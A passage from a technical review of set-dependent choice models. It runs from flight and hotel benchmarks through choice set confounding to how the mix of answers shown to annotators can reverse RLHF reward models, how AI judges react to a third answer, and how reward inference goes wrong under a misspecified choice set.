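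According to the text of the conference version, the basic model outperforms the baselines in all settings, but on news it is 0.7 points less accurate than the plain logit. The preprint by Rosenfeld and colleagues avoids this inconsistency because it reports only the extended model, which it calls set-dependent aggregation. According to a footnote in the conference version, every comparison with their model is statistically significant, with p below 0.007. This may be right, but a gain of 0.2 points is small even if it is statistically significant.

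The advantage on flights does not depend on short lists. This matters because the average search in the data offers 32 flights, so the main results leave out most searches. The preprint gives results for longer lists too:

| Longest list included | Flights: aggregation | Flights: plain logit | Hotels: aggregation | Hotels: plain logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45.4% | 38.4% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
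| 20 | 33.5% | 27.9% | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| 30 | 29.3% | 23.5% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| 40 | 26.6% | 22.3% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| 50 | 23.2% | 18.4% | – | – |

The two research groups used the same Expedia hotel data and got opposite results. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, set-dependent aggregation beats RankNet by almost eight points, while in Pfannschmidt and colleagues' tests RankNet wins by more than nine. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained and tested on lists from the same range of lengths, which suits their model. They also trained a RankNet with more than 500,000 parameters on only about 5,000 choices, while their own model had about 7,000 parameters on this data. Pfannschmidt and colleagues tuned the size of RankNet's network and trained it on about 78,000 searches. So a comparison between a set-aware model and a per-item model can depend more on how each was trained than on whether it uses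 the whole set.

Zhang and colleagues report that DeepHalo, a recent model that limits how many items can interact at once, predicts real and simulated choices at least as well as the strongest earlier models. If other real data resemble the San Francisco shopping trips, where second-order interactions were nearly enough, most of the gain from set-aware models comes from fairly simple interactions.

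### Violation capacity

Accuracy does not reveal how often a model lets other items change its prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure this with what they call violation capacity. Take an offered set, note which item the model picks, and remove each of the other items in turn. The violation capacity for that set is the share of removals after which the model picks something different. If a model picks flight a from a set of five, and removing one of the other four makes it pick b instead, the capacity is 1/4. Averaging over all sets gives the capacity of the model. In symbols,

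κ = average over sets s of (1 / (|s| − 1)) × (number of items x whose removal changes the pick),

where x is any item in s except the one the model picked. A per-item score satisfies the contraction condition, so its capacity is always zero. The formula in the preprint compares the new pick with the person's actual choice. A per-item model would then get a positive capacity simply by being wrong, so the later definition is better.

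As Rosenfeld and colleagues added score functions to their model, its accuracy and violation capacity both rose, with about 90% of the accuracy gain reached by the fourth function. They conclude that the model improves because it can depart further from IIA. This is plausible, but a larger model is more flexible in general, so both could rise without one causing the other.

More capacity does not always make a model more accurate. Deep Sets changed its pick after most removals but was still five points less accurate on flights. Set-dependent aggregation had a low capacity on the sets that the plain logit also got right, and a higher one on the others. Rosenfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that their model departs from IIA only where necessary. The pattern may have a simpler explanation, because the logit is most often right when one flight is clearly the best, and in such sets no sensible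 model would change its pick when a losing flight is removed.

A model can have a high violation capacity even when nobody's preferences depend on the set. Suppose 45% of people always choose "dog" as their favourite pet, and the other 55% choose "cat" or "feline", splitting evenly when both are available. With all three options, the best prediction is "dog", at 45% against 27.5% for each of the others. If "cat" or "feline" is removed, the one that remains gets 55% and becomes the best prediction. A perfect model of this population therefore has a violation capacity of 1 for this set.

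### When better predictions are not set effects

Two of Pfannschmidt and colleagues' problems show that accuracy gains are a poor measure of how much choices depend on the set. In both, each set contains ten films, each described by how well 1,128 tags fit it. The reference film is the one most similar to the others on average, and the model must find the film most like it in one problem and least like it in the other. The answer depends on the set by design, but in the most-similar problem the best set-aware model beats the best model that scores each film separately by only 0.6 points. If Expedia users chose this way, their choices would depend entirely on the set, yet set-aware models would gain almost nothing on the benchmark.

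In the web search data, by contrast, each document has a fixed grade of 0, 1 or 2 for its relevance to the query, and the subset problem counts those graded 1 or 2 as "chosen". Removing one document therefore can't change whether another counts as chosen. FETA still ranks a chosen document above a rejected one 84% of the time in the 2008 data, compared with 79% for the best per-item score. Unless the graders compared documents with each other, this gain cannot be a set effect. The other documents probably give the model information about the query that a single document's 46 features lack.

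A low score can also mean that a model has not learned the task. In a task of picking one copy of the most frequent digit, FETA and FATE both scored just under 30% in the earlier version of the paper. In the 2021 version, which searched over larger networks, FETA scored 91% and FATE scored 67%. Pfannschmidt and colleagues accept that set effects in their real data may be weak or that their models may not capture them fully.

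The seven-point gain on flights, the largest in the real data, seems to come mostly from weights that change from one set to another, rather than from the non-linearity of Rosenfeld and colleagues' model. In the preprint, they removed the model's S-shaped curve, so that within any one set the score was just a weighted sum of a flight's features. With up to 20 flights on offer, this version still predicted 33.3% of choices correctly, against 27.9% for the plain logit, which is also linear.

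However, the weights may change because the trip changes. The features include the origin and destination, which are the same for every flight in a search and so cancel in a linear logit. A set-aware model can use them to adjust the weights, and might learn that people on long routes care more about avoiding a change of planes. That preference doesn't depend on which other flights are on offer. A per-item network could learn it too, but RankNet, with 500,000 parameters and few examples, was a poor test of this. A logit that lets the trip's features change the weights would be a fairer comparison.

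Relative price is a related explanation. A $150 hotel may be the cheapest in one city and the most expensive in another, and one could give a per-item model the price rank as an extra feature. The score would then depend on the set, but in a simple way that needs no neural network. Rosenfeld and colleagues come close to testing this on the flight data. They compare their model with older ones that use simple reference points, such as the lowest score in the set or the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. Their model was more accurate than all of these, so a simple reference point doesn't seem to be enough.

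Mixed tastes are hard to dismiss as an explanation for these results. The mixed logit, which represents several types of people, is less accurate than the plain logit on all three of Rosenfeld and colleagues' datasets. But a mixed logit can always match the plain logit by making all its types the same, so its lower accuracy is probably due to overfitting or poor training and is little evidence of how much people's tastes differ. Mixed tastes are also hard to dismiss in the sushi survey, where FATE beats the best per-item score by five points. The survey pools 5,000 people, and the models did not use the information it includes about each person.

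A hotel's position on the screen can also create what looks like a set effect. People click more on hotels near the top of a list, and a site that sorts by price or popularity will move a hotel down when cheaper or more popular ones join the list. The hotel then loses clicks because of the others, even if users never compare them. A set-aware model can use the features of all the hotels to estimate roughly where each one appeared, which a per-item model cannot do. Expedia sorted some of the lists at random. This sorting effect could not explain a gain on those lists, but Pfannschmidt and colleagues report only a single figure for all lists together.

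### Offered sets that depend on the person

Random sorting changes the order of the hotels but not which hotels a user sees. Websites choose what to show based partly on what they know about the user, so the offered set carries information about their tastes. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) examines this problem with an example in which people choose among a cat, a dog and sometimes a fish.

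Suppose half the users are cat people, who choose the cat 75% of the time, and half are dog people, who choose it 25% of the time. Nobody chooses the fish, and seeing it doesn't affect anyone's choice between the cat and the dog. The website shows the fish to three quarters of the cat people but only one quarter of the dog people. Among users who see only the cat and the dog, the cat's share is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 25% = 37.5%. Among those who also see the fish, it is 62.5%. The fish seems to make the cat far more attractive only because the website shows it mostly to cat people.

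The cat's share rises when an option joins the set, which violates regularity. The decoy experiments assigned sets at random, so such a rise was good evidence against fixed tastes. It is much weaker evidence on a website, where the sets may be tailored to the users. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* states that a mixed logit can produce any choice probabilities if the offered set may depend on the person. So data on only what people saw and chose can't separate set effects from tailored sets, whatever the model or the amount of data. Information about the users helps only if it covers whatever determined the sets they saw.

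Significance tests, such as the one Seshadri and colleagues applied to travel surveys from the San Francisco Bay Area, have the same weakness. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* presents evidence of confounding in San Francisco surveys of commuting and shopping trips, where the offered set is the means of transport available to each person. People who can drive to work usually own a car, and car owners tend to like driving.

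A model trained on tailored sets can still predict well as long as the website keeps tailoring them in the same way. In the example, a set-aware model correctly predicts that 62.5% of users who are shown the fish will choose the cat. If the website starts showing the fish to everyone, the model will still predict 62.5%, but only 50% of users will choose the cat.

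## Reward models trained on human choices between AI answers

AI developers decide which answers their annotators compare, so the sets of answers don't have to depend on who is choosing, whereas the options on a website often do. But the mix of answers in each set still affects what a reward model learns, and with the wrong mix, the model gives its highest scores to the answers that most people like less.

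### From choices to a tuned language model

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see a prompt with two or more answers and pick the best one. The developer then fits a reward model r, usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Its input is the prompt and a single answer. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ log [exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))],

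where the outer sum runs over all the recorded choices, y is the answer that the annotator picked, and the inner sum runs over every answer y′ in the offered set. This is the usual loss for a logit, and r is a per-item score because the network never reads two answers together.

Finally, the developer tunes a language model to write answers with high rewards, subject to a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse, the best tuned model writes answer y with a probability proportional to

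p₀(y) × exp(r(y) × N/β),

where p₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, N is the number of recorded choices and β is the strength of the penalty. Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose the original model writes one type of answer 80% of the time and another type 20% of the time, and the rarer type has a reward that is 0.29 higher. If N/β is 10, the tuned model writes the rarer type 82% of the time.

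Some developers use direct preference optimization instead, which fits the language model to the choices without a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same tuned model in theory, so direct preference optimization has the same weakness.

### Pairs and triples

Xu and colleagues study a population in which each person wants one of two types of answer and is indifferent between answers of the same type, as with the "dog", "cat" and "feline" messages. Suppose 60% of people want type 1 and 40% want type 2.

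When a pair contains one answer of each type, 60% of people pick type 1, so the fitted reward of type 1 is higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. When both answers have the same type, people split evenly, which matches equal rewards. One score per type therefore fits all the pairs exactly, and we can't tell from the data that IIA is false.

Now suppose every offered set is a triple with two type 1 answers and one type 2 answer. The 60% who want type 1 split evenly between the two answers, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To reproduce these shares, the logit must give type 2 a reward log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 higher than type 1. The reward model now ranks the minority's answer first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

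In practice, the mix varies from set to set, because developers usually sample the answers from a language model. Let ζ be the share of type 1 among the sampled answers and n the number of answers per set. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reward model favours type 2 whenever the share of people who want type 1 is below

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

F is the average share of type 1 answers in sets that contain both types. If the rewards were equal, the logit would predict that people pick type 1 from these sets with a frequency of F. When people pick it less often than that, the best fit lowers its reward. For a language model that writes type 1 answers 80% of the time, the results are:

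| Answers per set | F(0.8) | Higher reward if 60% want type 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | Type 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.66 | Type 2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | Type 2 |

With random triples, the 60% majority is exactly at the threshold. One in five of the mixed triples has two type 2 answers and one type 1 answer, and these triples offset the bias from the others. Chance differences in the data then determine which type gets the higher reward.

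For pairs, F is 0.5 whatever the value of ζ, so the majority always prevails. For larger sets, F rises with ζ, so if the language model already writes mostly what the majority wants, it takes a larger majority for the reward model to get the order right. If the language model writes both types equally often, F is 0.5 for sets of any size.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices might give more robust results. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, doesn't help in their example. Each person who picks a type 1 answer from the triple adds one win for type 1 over type 2, while each person who picks the type 2 answer adds two wins for type 2. Per 100 people, type 1 gets 60 wins and type 2 gets 80, so the reward gap is again log(80/60) = 0.29. Asking people to rank all three answers would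 solve the problem, because each person would then contribute two comparisons between the types, and type 1 would win 60% of them.

Inclusive learning, a different training method, can fail even with pairs. It aims to produce a language model that reflects the mix of preferences in the population, and its reward is the logarithm of the model's probability of writing an answer. To match a 60:40 split, each type 1 answer must be 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 answer. But if there are 10 possible type 1 answers and 100 possible type 2 answers, their total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, so the model writes type 1 only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

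### An experiment with one question

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on a real reward model using a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The researchers collected 200 answers from each, half for training and validation and half for testing. They built two training sets of 800 queries. Queries in the first set had one answer from each model, and queries in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

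GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. With probability 0.3, it was instructed to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, and otherwise as someone who wanted to learn more. It picked an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether the query had two answers or four.

The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with an added output layer. After training on pairs, it predicted about 70% of the choices in 1,000 test pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. After training on sets of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it usually scored GPT-3.5's answer higher. The logit produces this reversal because three answers split GPT-4's 70%, leaving each with about 23%, less than the 30% for GPT-3.5's single answer.

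The researchers designed the experiment to produce this failure. Every large set had the same three-to-one mix, the two kinds of answer were easy to tell apart, and the annotators were simulated. Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results, but they report only this one. The experiment confirms that a neural network trained on such data makes the error the theory predicts. It is much weaker evidence about how often real training data resemble these data, especially since most developers collect pairs. Larger sets do arise when a language model suggests several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one.

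### Luce's condition and Arrow's condition

Two papers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean different conditions. Xu and colleagues correctly say that reward models assume one of them, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) correctly argues that training with these reward models violates the other.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an example with five people. Two of them rank red above green and green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red and red above green. Suppose the data contain every pair equally often, with everyone's preferences represented. Counting one point each time a person prefers a colour to another gives:

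| Colour | Points if the data contain only red and blue | Points if the data also contain green |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 3 | 6 |
| Red | 2 | 7 |
| Green | – | 2 |

This way of counting points is a voting rule called the Borda count. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with discovering that the usual fitting method ranks answers in the same order. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate matches its average win rate in the data, apart from a small correction for the penalty on large rewards. Without that penalty, the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although 60% of the people prefer blue. Green acts like a decoy for red, even though nobody's preferences in the example depend on the set of options.

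Luce's condition applies to the predictions of a single trained model. Once training has fixed the rewards, the predicted ratio of red to blue is the same in every set that contains both. This holds separately for the model trained with green and the one trained without it.

Arrow's condition requires that changes to the training data leave the order of red and blue the same unless someone changes how they rank those two colours. Adding green reverses their order, so the condition fails. It also fails if all three colours stay in the data and only the opinions about green change. If the two people who prefer red move green to last place, red still gets 7 points but blue gets 8 and wins, although everyone ranks red and blue as before.

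Arrow's condition comes from the theory of voting, which usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, and that each annotator sees only a few. The answers available for comparison depend on which ones a developer samples, and that sampling can determine which of two answers gets the higher reward.

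Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced the reversal with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by asking it for its favourite colour. When the data contained only red and blue, the model tuned with rewards nearly always answered blue. When the data also included green, it nearly always answered red. Each case used 2,048 simulated comparisons.

### Maximal lotteries and weighted fitting

As a remedy, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns a probability for each answer instead of a score. If one answer is drawn from the maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, then on average at least as many people prefer the first as prefer the second. In the example, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always picks blue, with or without green. If three people's preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each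 colour a probability of one third.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this result. The developer fits a preference function P(a, b) to human comparisons, then tunes the language model so that its answers do as well as possible against those of a competing model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people choose at random. In their experiment, a method of this kind answered blue in both cases. With cyclic preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model tuned with rewards settled on one.

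Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, the solution uses more than one answer only when no answer beats every other by majority vote. If one does, the solution always gives that answer, even if it wins each vote with only 51%. So a maximal lottery fixes the reversal caused by green, but the two people who prefer red never get red. The method also uses only comparisons between two answers, so it doesn't predict what people would choose from three answers.

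Procaccia and colleagues keep the reward model but change how it is fitted, because near-duplicate answers can distort the rewards even when all the data are pairs. Suppose every pair is compared equally often, and 60% of people prefer b to a, 80% prefer a to c, and 65% prefer b to c. The win rates of a add up to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and those of b to 0.6 + 0.65 = 1.25, so b gets the highest reward. If a near-duplicate of c is added and every pair is still compared equally often, the totals become 2.0 for a and 1.9 for b, so a moves ahead of b.

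Their weighted method gives less weight to answers that are very similar to others. In this example, halving the weights of c and its copy restores the original order. They prove that adding near-duplicates has only a limited effect on the resulting rewards. They also tested the method on answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators, and near-duplicates changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones. However, the developer has to decide how to measure similarity, and two answers with similar wording may differ in an important fact.

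Another option is to change the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that standard training respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each pair. With one label per pair, an answer that wins all its comparisons has the highest possible win rate. But a single evaluator's label may differ from what most people want. Taking a vote on each pair and recording only the winner would avoid this. In the colour example, blue would then win two comparisons, red one and green none.

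### Evidence from real choices

Real pairwise data fit one score per item less closely than the two-type population does. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site gives each model a Bradley-Terry score, so the win rates of A against B and B against C determine how often A should beat C.

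That prediction fails for closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Votes are more decisive when a given gap in scores produces more lopsided results. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as votes between unrelated models, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory.

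A nested logit produces this pattern if related models share a nest. In the nested logit notation above, a factor of 1.37 corresponds to an η of about 0.73. One explanation is that two similar answers differ in only a few details, so people agree more often about which is better. Votes were also more decisive between models with more similar wording.

It is unclear how far this applies to reward models. A leaderboard gives a language model one score for all prompts, while a reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt. If related models do well on the same prompts, combining prompts could produce the pattern. Bakshi and colleagues also found that when people chose between summaries, their votes were 1.17 times as decisive if the same model had written both, but this did not hold in the training part of the data alone. They consider the question unresolved. Correcting the leaderboard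 for related models barely changed its order.

Choices from three answers can cause errors, but they also contain information that pairs lack, as with Chidambaram and colleagues' opposite groups. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study the correlated probit, in which each person's scores come from a normal distribution and two similar answers can have correlated scores, so someone who likes "cat" probably likes "feline" too. They prove that the correlations can be determined from choices among three answers but never from pairs. The number of choices their method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers.

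They tested the model on preferences for sushi, jokes and films. Given a person's ranking of four items, it predicted which of two others the person preferred. On one sushi dataset, the probit was right 68% of the time after training on triples and 65% after training on pairs, compared with 66% for an ordinary logit. On most of the film data, the probit trained on triples did no better than the logit. The researchers attribute the small gains to large differences in the items' overall popularity, which a per-item score captures well.

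### AI judges that read several answers together

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and such a judge can read all the answers at once. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a third answer affects how the judge ranks two others. They took prompts with four answers, A, B, C and D, and had two Llama 3 models rank {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. These are the shares of cases in which replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B:

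| Judge | Third answer listed last | Third answer listed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B stayed in the same order, so swapping their positions can't explain the reversals. But reversal rates are much higher when the third answer comes first, so the layout matters as well as the content. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the judges reverse when they see the same three answers twice, so some of the reversals may be near-ties that the judges settled by chance.

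Bakshi and colleagues designed a test that also measures the direction of the effect. Eight language models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and four AI judges each picked the best of two or three answers. The researchers tested whether a near-copy of a model takes votes mainly from that model. If it does, the odds that a judge picks an outsider's answer over the model's should be higher when the third answer comes from the near-copy than when it comes from an unrelated model of similar strength. The log-odds were 0.10 higher on average with the near-copy, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16.

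The increase of 0.10 is small. It would be about log 2 = 0.69 if a model and its near-copy simply split one group of voters, as in Xu and colleagues' theory. Comparing choices on the same prompt reduced it to 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. So part of the 0.10 probably comes from related models doing well on the same prompts. There is little evidence from people. In a dataset where 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, clearly took votes from each other in this way.

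In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger test on a different task. The system they tested, Jev, takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The options were topics or customer requests, not AI answers. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev.

Every kind of added option changed the odds between the right option and the strongest wrong one. The typical shift in the log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for random variation between identical calls. Adding an option similar to the wrong one moved the odds towards the right one by 0.10, which is a similarity effect, whereas an attraction effect would have moved them the other way. The researchers chose the added options for their similar names, not because they were clearly worse than the wrong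 option, so the test did not closely replicate the decoy experiments with people.

Jev dealt with duplicates much better than a per-item score would. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong option, the probability of the right one fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under Luce's condition, it would have fallen to about 49%.

Scoring the options separately largely removes these set effects. When the researchers asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option, adding other options hardly changed the answers. But the option with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the full list. With 128 options, separate scoring was 69.3% accurate, compared with 84.9% for choosing from the full list.

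Tripathi and colleagues found that judges were harder to mislead when they scored each answer separately. The researchers rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style without changing its facts. Judges that compared two answers changed their verdict in about 35% of cases, and those that scored answers separately did so in about 9%. Reading answers together may help a judge notice relevant differences, but it can also give more weight to style. Part of the gap may come from the scoring scale, because when two answers were equally good, separate scores tied in 85 to 93% of cases and pairwise verdicts in only 2 to 7%.

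A reward model could also take all the answers as input together, using FETA or an attention layer. Trained on both pairs and triples from Xu and colleagues' population, it could learn that type 1 wins 60% of mixed pairs and that, in the triple, the type 2 answer has a share of 0.4 and the two type 1 answers have 0.3 each. But the developer would still have to choose which sets to use when tuning the language model. Rewarding the most popular answer in sets like that triple would again favour type 2, even if every prediction were correct.

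## Whether a learner should copy set effects or correct for them

In Simonson's experiment, 39% of students chose a 24-mpg car over a 33-mpg one when there was no decoy, 62% did when the 24-mpg car beat the decoy, and 23% did when the 33-mpg car beat the decoy. A dealer deciding how many of each car to order wants a model that reproduces all three figures. An agent using the same data to buy one car for a student wants to know which car is better for that student, but which car most students chose depended on the decoy.

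Predicting what a person will pick therefore differs from learning what the person values. A set-dependent score can be used directly for prediction. Pfannschmidt and colleagues call U(x, Q) a utility, but explain that it reflects the propensity of x to be chosen. Treating it as a measure of value also requires an assumption about why the other options change the choice.

Scoring each item without regard to the set doesn't correct for set effects, because the fitted scores still depend on the set people chose from. In the group with the first decoy, 62% chose the 24-mpg car and 33% the 33-mpg car, so a logit fitted to their choices puts the 24-mpg car ahead by log(62/33) = 0.63. In the other group, the shares were 23% and 76%, and the same model fitted to those choices puts the 33-mpg car ahead by 1.20.

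### What the decoy leaves unchanged

The argument for correcting set effects is that a decoy changes which option people choose without changing what the options are worth. The third car did not affect the mileage or ride of the other two, and at most 5% of students chose it. The benefit a student gets from driving one car for years can't depend on a car they didn't buy. So if a student's choice changes with the decoy, at least one of the two choices is a mistake, unless the cars are equally good for that student. An agent that copied the effect would buy different cars depending on which inferior ones were in stock.

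But it is not obvious what baseline a learner should correct towards. A pair of cars is also an offered set, so there is no reason to treat the choice between two as neutral. If Howes and colleagues are right that people use comparisons with a third option as extra evidence, the choice from three may be more accurate than the choice from two. Correcting may also matter little, because attraction effects occur mainly when people are nearly indifferent between the options. And when the task is to find the odd one out, the right answer depends on the other options, so correcting for their influence would remove it.

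### Manners and information

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of Sen's examples is a dinner guest who, like Erna, leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. In another, a person chooses tea at a distant acquaintance's house over staying at home, but stays at home when the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Neither person seems confused, though both violate the contraction condition.

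In the tea example, the guest learns about the house from what the host offers. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) explains the switch with a fixed preference ranking of four outcomes, from best to worst: tea in a house without cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house with cocaine, and taking cocaine. When the host offers only tea, the guest doesn't know which kind of house it is and accepts the risk. Once the host also offers cocaine, the guest knows the house has it and prefers to stay at home.

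A learner that removed this set effect would send the guest to a house that the guest wants to avoid. A learner that copied it would do better, but only when guests find out about the cocaine from the offer. If a friend had already warned the guest, that learner would wrongly predict a visit when the host mentions only tea.

Bossert and Suzumura explain the apple example by adding a list of forbidden choices to the usual theory. Each entry pairs a set of options with an item that the norm forbids choosing from that set. The chosen item must be at least as good as the other permitted items, but it need not be as good as the forbidden ones. One stable preference can then explain both of the guest's choices. When there is one apple, good manners forbid taking it, so leaving it is no evidence that the guest dislikes apples. When there are two, the guest may take one and does, which shows that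 the guest likes an apple at least as much as nothing.

This works only if somebody supplies the norm. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list that leaves at least one permitted item in each set. A list that forbids everything except what the person picked fits any single choice function, whatever preference we assume, including the reverse of the true one. The students who switched between rescue plans might prefer b throughout but follow a rule against picking b when c is present. The recorded choices don't rule this out, though hardly anyone would believe it, given what we know about students and manners.

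### Why the base score is not the true preference

A pairwise model may seem to separate true preferences from set effects by itself, because a learner could keep the base score v(x) as the true preference and discard the interaction terms.

However, as with FETA, choices do not determine the base scores. When a model adds up its interaction terms, raising the base score of item a by any number k and adding k to the score of every other item whenever a is present does not change any prediction.

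Given suitable interaction terms, these base scores all fit the example from Seshadri and colleagues in which adding c raises a's share from 11% to 80%:

| Convention | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No base scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each item's effects on the others add up to zero | −2.78 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| As in the first row, with k = 2 for item a | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The three versions predict the same choices from every possible set, so we could not tell them apart with more data. A fitting program will return one of them because of a convention or a penalty on large values, so the ranking of the base scores depends on that convention or penalty.

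Zhang and colleagues accept that choices identify only relative effects, yet they describe Pepsi as inherently preferred to Coke whatever the context. They base this on the gap between the two colas' scores when they are the only options, where Pepsi takes 98% of the market. But that gap includes the effect of each cola on the other. When either cola is offered with only 7-Up, it gets exactly 50%.

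### Human feedback as a choice from a set

Researchers who train robots from human behaviour usually want to learn what people value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options. The learner must specify the set Q of things the person could have done, and a grounding function ψ that maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The probability that the person picks option c is then

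p(c | r, Q) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the reward, β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and the sum runs over every option c′ in Q. The learner starts with a belief about which reward functions are likely and updates it with Bayes' rule after each choice.

| What the person does | Options | What the learner infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks one of two robot movements | The two movements | The person prefers that movement |
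| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Standing still is better than what the robot was about to do |
| Tells the robot not to go into the water | All the instructions the person might have given | The robot should still move, or the person would have told it to do nothing |

The formula is the multinomial logit with a per-item reward, so it obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). But the same behaviour can still be evidence of different values depending on the alternatives. For example, someone who takes the stairs when the lift is broken has not shown that they like stairs.

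A learner knows the options when a person compares two movements, but when a person demonstrates a task, it has to guess what else they could have shown. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to a worse reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on simulated feedback. They assumed that each demonstration was chosen over random behaviour, which worked better than assuming it was chosen over other imperfect attempts.

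Decoys can mislead a learner even when it knows the exact set of options. With Simonson's cars, a learner using the formula would still infer opposite rewards from the two groups. To correct for this, the learner needs a term for the decoy's effect, and it must either assume the size of that term or get it from information other than the choices.

### When the learner assumes the wrong set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

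Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the shopper caring about packaging and 50% to the shopper caring about price, and that a shopper who sees both packs buys the one that matches that preference 90% of the time. After the purchase, the robot assigns a 90% probability to packaging. That probability would stay at 50% if the robot had the information that the shopper noticed only one pack.

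Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids where a robot has to reach a goal and may cross lava. A simulated person demonstrates the best route among those they consider, and the robot infers how much the person minds lava and long routes. The robot's regret is the reward it loses by assuming the wrong set of routes instead of the right one, so a negative number means that the error helped. Each row averages 24 cases:

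| Robot's assumed set | Did the person consider the best route? | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the robot often chose the same route despite the error. The figure of 2.06 reflects a few very bad choices, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

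The first two rows mirror each other because, when the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. If each swapped pair is also as likely to occur as the original, the expected regret is zero, although an individual robot can still lose from such errors.

In the worst cases, the robot learns the opposite of what the person prefers. For example, the person considers only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes that the person chose from a set containing that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the rejected route. Because the chosen route is the worst in this assumed set, the robot concludes that the person prefers lava and longer routes.

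Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt. If the set includes everything the person considered, and the person considered at least two options that were not equally good, it must contain something worse than the person's choice. This is sensible but can fail. The robot in the peanut example assumed too large a set, and because the shopper noticed only one pack, it still drew the opposite conclusion. In another of their tests, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, while the robot's set had one extra route that avoided the lava, which caused a regret of 0.67.

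### Choosing the offered set

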